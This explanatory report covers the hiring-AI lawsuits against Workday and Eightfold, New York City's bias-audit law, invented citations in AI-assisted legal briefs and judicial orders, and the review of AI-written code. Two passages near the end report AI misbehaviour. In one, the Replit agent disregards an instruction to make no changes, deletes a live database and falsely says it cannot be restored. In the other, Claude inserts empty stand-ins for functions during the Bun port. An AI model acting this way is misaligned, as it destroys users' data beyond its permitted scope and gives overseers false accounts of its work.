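The leading US lawsuit over AI screening concerns Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and manage applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims of disparate impact continue.

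One feature in dispute, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it does not recommend anyone because its customers make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rejected that argument at this early stage, because software can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone. A "low" match that reaches the employer might count as a refusal to recommend. But Workday would not be responsible as the employer's agent if the software merely applied a rule the employer had chosen.

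That order, of 16 May 2025, let Mobley notify people aged 40 or over who had applied through the platform since September 2020 and whom Workday's AI had not recommended. They could then choose to join the age claim. The court applied a legal standard close to whether the allegations were plausible, and it made no finding that the software discriminates. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, though many of those would not meet these criteria.

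In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the applicants. She held that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. She also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Maatman and colleagues, who work for the law firm Duane Morris, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that privilege can protect the results. That may be sound legal advice, but it means a vendor can truthfully advertise its testing while keeping the results from applicants. An employer that wants to see the results should secure that right before it signs the contract.

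On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under California's employment law to proceed because the applicants had alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also kept a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave, brought by Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Duane Morris notes that Workday had argued only that Hughes lacked permission to add this theory, so the judge did not test how strong it was. She dismissed a new claim of bias against Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked for permission to bring it.

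The applicants asked the court in September to let them sue as a class. Their experts report that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. That figure is strong evidence against chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the disparity, as the earlier example of a million applicants in each group showed. The applicants also point to rejections that arrived at night or within a very short time. The AI could have made those rejections, but an employer's fixed rule, such as a required licence, would reject people just as quickly.

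Workday denies the claims and told ITPro, in *'The claims in the suit are false'*, that its software judges applicants by their qualifications and does not consider protected characteristics such as race or age. Even if that is true, the software could still have a disparate impact, because qualifications include employment dates, which can act as a proxy for age. Determining whether it does would require data on who passed, broken down by group.

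On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request for a class and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says that most of its customers have never used the skills-matching feature, according to a Reuters report on Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. It also says it sees no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. In 2025 the court had suggested using graduation years instead, which could give a rough estimate of the ratio if employers have those dates.

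Judge Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged anyone, and a ruling on who may sue together would not decide that.

### The suit over Eightfold's scores

Applicants cannot challenge a score they do not know exists. In January 2026 two California applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. According to Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire*, they say that Eightfold compiled data about them, scored applicants from zero to five and let employers discard those with low scores before anyone had read their applications. They do not claim that the ranking is biased.

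Their case relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which gives people rights over reports that companies sell about them. If Eightfold's scores count as such reports, applicants could see them and dispute mistakes before an employer acted on them. That would help someone whose résumé the software had misread, although a score free of such mistakes could still rest on a poor method. The National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) notes that Eightfold could argue that it does not assemble information for the purpose the law describes.

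Eightfold denies the allegations. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs reports that a spokesperson said the company uses only information from candidates and its customers and does not "scrape social media and the like". In 2024 the federal consumer finance agency issued guidance that supported the applicants' reading of the law, but later withdrew it. European law addresses the issue more directly by giving people some rights to an explanation.

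### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends applicants. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance.

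The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law does not require ratios for age or disability, which are central to the Workday case, and it sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although anyone suing under other laws could use that ratio as evidence.

For tools that produce a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the few applicants whom recruiters see. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 younger and 1,000 older applicants, and 500 from each group score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top 200 applications, 130 from younger applicants and 70 from older ones, then older applicants get read at 0.54 times the rate of younger ones.

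Few employers have published audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer need not publish anything if it concludes that the law doesn't cover its tool. That conclusion is easy to reach, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters "also consider" the score may decide it is exempt. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives reason to doubt that judgement, because people who called the AI's advice unimportant still followed some of it.

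The city has done little to test employers' claims. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department also relied mainly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if nobody has told them that software screened their application.

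## Checking AI-assisted legal research and drafting

A lawyer can check a brief without knowing how the model wrote it, because a judge decides whether to accept the argument based on statutes and court decisions that other people can look up. But those checks do not show whether the draft omits a decision that defeats her client's claim, since every sentence in it may still be accurate.

### Four errors, from easiest to hardest to find

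The easiest error to find is a citation to a case that does not exist. Legal citations follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume, page, court and year, and an LLM can fill that pattern with invented details. No lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a case is real is to look it up, as the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

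Software can do most of the work of checking that cited cases exist. It should compare names as well as numbers, because an invented case may be cited with the volume and page numbers of a real one. A person still has to investigate any case the software cannot find, since some databases lack very recent or unpublished decisions. The lawyer should also open the decision itself, because a search result does not prove that a case exists. Judges now name invented cases in real opinions when they criticise the lawyers who cited them, and legal databases have had to decide how to represent those cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses this problem.

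If a cited case turns out to be invented, the sentence that relied on it needs a real source or has to be removed. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, a federal court in Oregon found in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* that deleting the false cases while keeping the statements of law did not count as a correction.

An AI system may also attribute an invented quotation to a real case. Software can search the decision for the exact words, but it will also flag legitimate quotations in which the lawyer has changed a tense or left out a phrase. A lawyer still needs to read the text around any quotation the software finds, because the words may come from a dissenting judge or from the court's summary of an argument it rejected.

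It takes longer to detect that a real case does not support the claim it is cited for. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions, describes a Florida lawyer who relied on *Trilogy Communications v. Times Fiber* for a point about breach of contract. The case exists, but it concerned a patent and contains no such principle. Citator software helps with one version of this error by listing later decisions that limited or overturned a case. An LLM can also compare the claim with the decision and flag a likely mismatch, but it can misread the decision as the drafting model did. Someone with legal training has to read the passage, decide whether the court ruled on the point or only mentioned it, and compare the facts with the client's.

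An omitted authority or argument is the hardest error to find because the draft contains no text to check. The best check is for a lawyer to do some research before reading the draft, then compare her list of cases and arguments with the draft's. She can also use software to list later cases that cite those in the draft, or put the same question to a second research tool. Either method may find a missing case, but it can't show that nothing else is missing. An omitted argument may also belong to a different area of law, which a search based on the draft would not cover. A colleague who receives only the facts of the dispute is more likely to think of it.

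Harder checks take longer. In an invented example, a brief has 40 citations and 20 quotations. A lawyer needs one minute to confirm each case, two minutes to check each quotation, and ten minutes to read each case and see whether it supports the brief. The first two checks take 80 minutes, and the reading takes six hours and 40 minutes. Software would save most of the 80 minutes. A firm that applies the break-even rule to a drafting tool also needs to count the reading time and any research it does to look for omissions.

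### The odds that a brief contains an invented case

A low error rate per citation can still produce a high error rate per brief. If each of a brief's 40 citations has an independent 2 percent chance of being invented, the chance that all 40 are real is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent, so the brief has about a 55 percent chance of containing at least one invented case.

Spot checks do little to reduce this risk. If exactly one of the 40 cases is invented, a lawyer who looks up ten at random has a 75 percent chance of missing it. If she looks up all 40 and catches 95 percent of the invented ones, the share of citations that are invented falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance of filing a brief with an invented case falls to about 4 percent.

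Real errors are probably not independent, because an LLM that lacks good sources on a topic may invent several cases about it. If one brief in ten contained eight invented cases and the other nine contained none, the average rate would still be 2 percent, but only 10 percent of briefs would be affected. Most clients would be better off, but a client whose lawyer filed the brief with eight false citations would be much worse off.

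### Why tools that search real cases still err

Many legal research products try to keep the LLM from making things up by using retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a database of real legal documents for passages that resemble the lawyer's question. It then gives the question and the best matches to the LLM, which writes an answer that cites them. The lawyer can usually open each source from the answer.

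This makes an invented case less likely, but both steps can introduce errors. The search may return a decision from the wrong state, or miss the leading case because that case uses different words from the question. The LLM may then treat a losing party's argument as the court's ruling, or add a claim from its training that isn't in any of the passages. For example, a lawyer might ask whether a landlord must give notice before keeping a deposit. The tool could retrieve a real decision that discusses notice at length but overlook the final paragraph, where the court decided the case on other grounds. The answer would then misstate the law even though its link led to a real case.

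In 2023 some legal research vendors advertised their products as eliminating hallucinations or providing "hallucination-free" citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first preregistered test of these claims, which covered Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Each product hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

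Those rates do not fit the calculation for the 40 citations because they are per question. The team also counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so many of the failures involved real cases. The products have also changed since 2024, although UNC Law Library was still giving the same range in June 2026.

Later court cases show that the problem has persisted, but not how common it is. Charlotin records that lawyers in *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), when required to explain one invented case and two misrepresented ones, said they had used Lexis+ AI and pointed to its advertising. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the appeals court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal publisher sponsors the tool.

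### What law students gained from AI

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a newer randomised trial, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) compared Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval, with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model with no legal database. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 law students each completed six tasks, such as writing a client email, drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. The researchers randomly assigned each student two tasks to do with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI.

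Both tools improved the quality of the work as well as its speed. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) notes that earlier research had already established the gain in speed. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial in which students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

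Students using o1-preview handed in more invented material than those using Vincent, who handed in about as much as students working without AI. This is encouraging evidence for retrieval, and it is compatible with the Stanford results, because users may catch a tool's wrong answers or never rely on them. But both products are now old, and nobody had to defend the work in front of a judge. A memo can earn a high mark for its analysis and still contain an invented case that would get a lawyer sanctioned for filing it.

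In April 2026 four University of Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, published another randomised trial with about 100 students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent, and that using it at the start of the work did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles. The second result matters because a lawyer who no longer understands the law is unlikely to notice that an argument is missing. A single experiment cannot show how years of relying on AI affect that understanding.

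### What Charlotin's database counts

The best-known record of legal errors involving AI is Charlotin's database. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The AI use may be established or only alleged. Charlotin leaves out cases where only an opponent claimed that the material was invented, except for some where the material was allegedly in a judge's own decision.

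The total includes more than sanctioned lawyers. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. Many entries record only a warning, and Vaquill found that 116 of the lawyer entries were marked as involving a professional sanction. Among lawyers' cases with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000.

US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers may be making these errors, but judges may also be checking more citations, and more people may be sending Charlotin their findings.

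Nobody can calculate an error rate from these numbers. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, a court writes about it and the decision reaches Charlotin. The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. In the United States this year, 361 cases would be 0.7 percent of 50,000 such filings, but 0.007 percent of five million. The database's categories include fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law, but it is less able to capture missing arguments, because a court has no reason to discuss an omission that nobody noticed.

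The same gap makes comparisons between tools or firms unreliable. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the lawyer entries. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. The Straits Times article says Charlotin's data suggest that specialised tools are more reliable. That may be true, but we can't tell from the counts without knowing how much work lawyers do with each product. An analysis of 114 US cases for Stanford CIS found that 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or small firms. They may have fewer people to check citations, or they may file a large share of the kinds of documents in which courts find these errors.

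### A brief with 14 invented cases

*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, shows how a lawyer can review a draft repeatedly without checking its citations. In June 2025 the defendant's lawyer filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the case. The brief cited 60 decisions, 14 of which did not exist. The lawyer never checked the citations himself, though he said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026).

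Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain. His response, which also appeared to be AI-generated, contained another false citation, and so did another brief he submitted a few days before the hearing. Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks Of Using Unchecked AI In Litigation* reports that he blamed "sophisticated AI hallucination mechanisms". Failla objected to his refusal to verify the AI's results after repeated warnings, and found that he had acted in bad faith. She wrote that she did not oppose using AI for legal research.

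In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the opposing lawyer who had reported the false citations. Few cases end this badly, but here the lawyer skipped a check and the client suffered the heaviest penalty.

Three rounds of AI review offered little protection because another LLM can accept an invented case as readily as the first one produced it, unless the software looks the case up. A Louisiana lawyer made a similar mistake in 2026. After his law clerk found false quotations in a draft written with Claude, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven invented or misrepresented quotations, The Straits Times reports.

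### Two federal judges who withdrew their orders

In the summer of 2025, two US judges withdrew rulings after their own offices failed to catch AI errors. One of them, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case on 30 June. According to a letter from Grassley (2025), who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, the defendants' lawyers wrote to Neals three weeks later to say that the opinion attributed quotations to their clients that the clients denied making, included quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of cases, sometimes giving the opposite result.

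In his reply, Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone. His office and the intern's school both already prohibited this. TribLive reports that the opinion had also gone out before its usual review. The ban offered no protection once the intern ignored it, because nobody checked the draft with possible AI use in mind. Neals has since put his AI policy in writing and strengthened his review process.

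Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes errors in a 20 July order by Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi that temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools. The order cited an appeals decision that did not exist, named the wrong parties, misquoted the law and relied on statements from fictitious people. The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and Wingate replaced the order three days later.

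Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft, and that his office had published an early version by mistake. That version had missed several levels of review, including a software check of its citations. He now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before he sees it, and staff attach a printed copy of each cited case to the final draft.

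Printing the cases is a good way to catch invented ones, since nobody can print a decision that does not exist. It also makes false quotations easier to spot, though it does not ensure that anyone reads the cases. It would not have caught the misquoted law or the fictitious witnesses, which someone has to check against the statute and the case file.

The explanation that the wrong draft went out does not account for all the errors. Wingate's replacement order also cited a nonexistent ruling, according to Stieber (2026) in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*. In both cases, the parties, not the judges' own staff, found the original errors.

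On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the Mississippi case to a different judge. It also overturned a later, longer-lasting order that Wingate had issued in August 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). The appeals judges found that Wingate had failed to work out what the law covered and weigh its unconstitutional uses against its constitutional ones, as Supreme Court precedent required. This was the order's main legal fault, and looking up every citation would not have revealed it. The judges suggested that his "AI agent" might be to blame, but a judge can also skip a legal test without using AI.

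### The duty to verify and the cost of neglecting it

US lawyers were responsible for what they filed long before LLMs existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it. Charlotin quotes *Russell v. Mells* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court said lawyers must read the authorities they cite to determine "that the authorities stand for the propositions for which they are cited". The court referred the lawyer in that case to the state bar.

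This duty covers the first three errors, and courts have begun to ask lawyers for proof that they have met it. Florida's rules now require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. Individual judges have required more of people who had already filed false citations. Charlotin lists a Georgia lawyer who must swear with every filing that he has personally checked each citation and quotation, and a Montana litigant who must supply a paper copy of every source. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone to file a certificate about AI but decided against it.

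Omissions are harder to address through rules. American lawyers must tell a court about binding decisions directly against their client that the other side has not mentioned, but only if they know of them. A lawyer whose research tool missed such a decision may not know of it. Her general duty of competence still applies. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill, says that the amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. That allows a light check of an internal summary, but it does not excuse citing a case in court that nobody has read.

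Lawyers who discover a false citation after filing should tell the court and their opponent at once. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

Much of the work created by a false citation falls on people who never chose to use AI. If a lawyer skips a two-hour check and her opponent and the judge's clerk each have to do it instead, they spend four hours to save her firm two. They may spend longer, because someone who cannot find a case has to search several databases before concluding that it does not exist.

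A Canadian tribunal described this burden in *Simpson v. Hung Long Enterprises* (2025), where neither side had a lawyer. One side cited four invented cases, including one to support the opposite of what the law says, and the other side's owner spent hours on research trying to understand an argument that made no sense. The tribunal awarded him 500 Canadian dollars for his time.

False citations can also mislead judges. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer used three AI products, two of them made for legal work, to outline a brief. Colleagues at two firms put the outline's false citations into the filed brief without checking them. The official hearing the dispute noticed two problems, but the corrected brief still contained six AI errors. He ordered the firms to pay $31,100 and wrote that he had almost included the false material in one of his own orders.

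## Reviewing code written by AI

Code is easier to check than a sepsis score or a ranking of applicants, because people can read it and run it. If an agent changes how an online shop calculates tax, a programmer can read the edited lines, place a test order for $100 and see whether the tax is right.

Both steps have limits. AI can produce code faster than anyone can read it, and running a program shows only what happens in the cases someone tried. A correct result on the $100 order doesn't show whether the program would correctly handle a customer returning half of it. Software teams therefore combine several checks that tend to miss different errors.

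### Six checks and what each tends to miss

Suppose a team asks an agent to let customers download their old invoices. The first check is the specification, a written statement of what the change should do, which will lack any requirement its author didn't think of. For example, "Customers can download their invoices" leaves out the requirement that a customer must not see anyone else's. An agent could satisfy that sentence with code that shows any invoice to anyone who changes a number in the web address. Adding the missing requirement at this stage takes one sentence and may save the team from having to write to every customer after release.

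AI agents often write tests along with the code, but if an agent has misread the request, its tests may contain the same mistake and pass. Someone else should write tests from the specification before seeing the code. For example, that person might test whether a logged-in customer can open another customer's invoice. Independent tests still miss problems that the specification doesn't cover and the tester didn't think of, and they often miss faults that appear only under heavy use or with unusual data.

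Automated security analysis searches the code for patterns known to be dangerous, such as a password stored in a file or a library with a published flaw. It covers every line in minutes, but it also raises false alarms. It is much weaker at finding a missing permission check, because code without one looks normal and only the company's own rules determine who may see, for example, an invoice.

A human reviewer can ask whether the change makes sense for the company and whether the code already does the same thing somewhere else. Reviewers tend to miss faults that depend on code outside the altered lines. The effort should match the risk. A spelling correction on a help page needs a glance, while a change to payments, permissions or stored data may need two people and an hour. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code review experience who had encountered AI-written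 changes. They proposed safeguards such as asking for evidence suited to the risk of each change and sending the change to whoever is responsible for that part of the code. The survey did not test whether these safeguards reduce errors.

A staged release gives the change to a small share of users first. This is good at revealing crashes and slowdowns that affect many people but often misses rare faults. If a fault affects one user in 10,000 and the team starts with 2,000 of its 200,000 users, the chance that anyone in the first group will encounter it is only about 18 percent. About 20 people would encounter it after the full release. A fault that exposes invoices without causing an error may go unnoticed at any stage.

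The last safeguard is a way to reverse the change. A team that has kept the previous version and practised restoring it can often do so in minutes. But restoring old code does not bring back deleted records, which have to be recovered from a backup, and nothing can retrieve invoices that strangers have already downloaded.

### How much time reviewers have

Human review is the hardest of these checks to expand. Consider a hypothetical team that reviews 20 changes a week for 30 minutes each, which takes 10 hours. If the number of changes grows by a factor of 2.09, to about 42 a week, the same 10 hours leave about 14 minutes for each. Keeping the 30 minutes would take 21 hours.

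*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before someone merges it into the main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many.

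AI probably did not cause all of that increase. The main estimate, which compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its previous level. Other methods gave smaller effects, and the company's conditions were unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools. Whatever the cause, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

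The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. If the changes in the invented example grew in the same way, the reviewers' time per line would fall from about 51 seconds to 14.

The company mostly closed the gap with automated review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around 50 percent. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that reviewers had little time for the extra work. The figures do not prove that people stopped reading the code, since a reviewer may read good code carefully and have no comments.

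Other evidence about how often this happens is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. A few people who submit many AI-written changes with little review could explain this. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, most pull requests written by people with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with no established responsibility for the code submitted 67.5 percent of them.

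A team that can't add reviewers can still choose which changes its reviewers spend the most time on. Suppose 12 of the 42 weekly changes affect payments, permissions or stored data. Giving each of those the full 30 minutes takes six hours and leaves eight minutes for each of the other 30 changes. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review, and setting targets for how much of the code people review as well as how much the team produces.

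### What flat merge and revert rates leave out

The company's quality figures did not fall sharply as human review declined. He and colleagues describe the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, as essentially flat, although it fell gradually from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

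These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is the weakest of them, because it depends on how strict the reviewers are. If an automated reviewer approves changes that a person would have questioned, the merge rate can stay the same while the code gets worse. The revert rate is better, but it includes a fault only if someone notices it and undoes the change. Developers often leave a faulty change in place and fix it with a later one. He and colleagues looked for such fixes but could not match them to the original faults, because they had no data on which files the fixes changed. They also had no data on outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code had become to maintain.

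The number of faults can also grow while the fault rate stays flat. If 2 percent of changes need reversing, a company that goes from 1,000 changes a month to 3,100 goes from 20 reversals a month to 62. Each faulty change may affect users before anyone reverses it.

Duplicated code causes problems that neither rate would measure. If an agent writes a second tax calculation instead of using the existing one, both work until the tax rate changes and a programmer updates only one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for such duplicates in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project. They compared each new function, a named block of code that does one job, with every function already in the project, and recorded the similarity score of the closest match in each pull request. A score of 1 would mean that the two functions were essentially the same. The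 average was 0.287 for AI-written pull requests and 0.153 for human-written ones.

The score measures similarity, and two functions can resemble each other for good reasons, so the result does not mean that 29 percent of the AI's code was duplicated. It also comes from a single project, where agents may have been given different kinds of work than people were. Still, it suggests a fault that a reviewer with 14 minutes could easily miss, because finding a duplicate means searching code that the pull request doesn't show.

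In 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments on AI-written changes were more often neutral or positive in tone than on human-written ones. They suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. Another explanation is that people have less reason to get annoyed at software than at a colleague. A comment's tone is weak evidence of whether the reviewer looked for duplicate code.

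The company's target measured code changes rather than finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Output increased much less at the later stages of production than at the earlier ones.

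| What developers produced | Output after adopting all three generations of AI tools, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In the four app marketplaces they also studied, the number of new apps had generally grown, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Their data can't show whether the extra apps were poor or users had not found them. A count of releases also understates the gain if each release now contains more, and the study leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Even so, the findings are a strong reason not to treat the amount of code as a measure of value. A team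 has to check or maintain the extra code even if nobody uses the result.

### Porting Bun without reading every line

In May 2026 one programmer merged a change of about a million lines that nobody had read in full. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Bun's makers count more than 22 million downloads a month. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, so these figures come from a company describing its own product.

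At an assumed 400 lines an hour, reading the new code would have taken one person about 63 weeks full-time. Sumner relied on other evidence. He had an unusually exact specification, because the old program already did what the new one should do, and he told Claude to stay as close to it as possible. The tests were also independent of the new code. Bun's developers had written them earlier, in a third language, so they worked on both versions. On one Linux system they made more than 1.3 million individual checks. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he confirmed they were running. This mattered because Claude had at one point put empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile.

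Two other Claude sessions reviewed every change. They received the code without the reasoning of the session that had written it, and were told to look for ways it could fail. One of the faults they caught would have released memory that another part of the program was still using. Sumner checked whether the reviewers were finding real discrepancies and read many of the old and new files side by side.

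He merged the port on 14 May, after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports. Users could try it in an early edition, but he did not release it as a finished version. From 17 June, Anthropic included it in Claude Code, its programming tool. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, which independently confirms that Anthropic shipped the port, but not that it works well. The team also ran Bun's parsers, the parts that interpret files, on automatically generated inputs 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

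By 8 July the team had fixed all 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Many came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One such line checked for an error and also performed a step that the program needed. Zig ran the line every time, but Rust removes such checks from the version that users receive, so the step ran only in the developers' version. In another case, a temporary value lowered the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

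The port also copied at least one old mistake, because testing whether two programs behave alike does not show whether the original was right. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs found in the last Zig version, which suggests it is more reliable overall. However, the 19 regressions are only those that people had found in the first eight weeks, before the official release.

The evidence justified merging the port and trying it with early users. The same approach doesn't work as well for ordinary work, because a team that asks an agent for a new feature has no earlier program to compare it with, nor a million existing checks to run. Such a team needs people to read more of the code, even though the change may be a thousand times smaller.

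### A deleted database at Replit

Bun's checks came before release, but an agent can also do damage without proposing any code for review. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts its customers' software. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database. According to the agent's messages, he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

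Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and said it should never have been possible. He said the company had begun to separate the development database from the one that holds live data. It was also working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without it changing their code.

Careful code review would not have prevented this loss, because the agent acted directly on the data. Lemkin's instruction was not enough either, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the records. Replit's main remedy was to remove that access during development rather than ask users to approve more actions. Removing access is usually the better approach for irreversible actions, because a person who approves dozens of commands an hour may approve the wrong one.

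### Whether AI should review AI-written code

If reviewers have too little time, a team could let AI do the reviewing, since it is available at any hour and can cover every change. The best comparison of AI and human reviewers is *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and 2025. Many reviewers had proposed specific replacement code, and the study measured how often developers adopted it.

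| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
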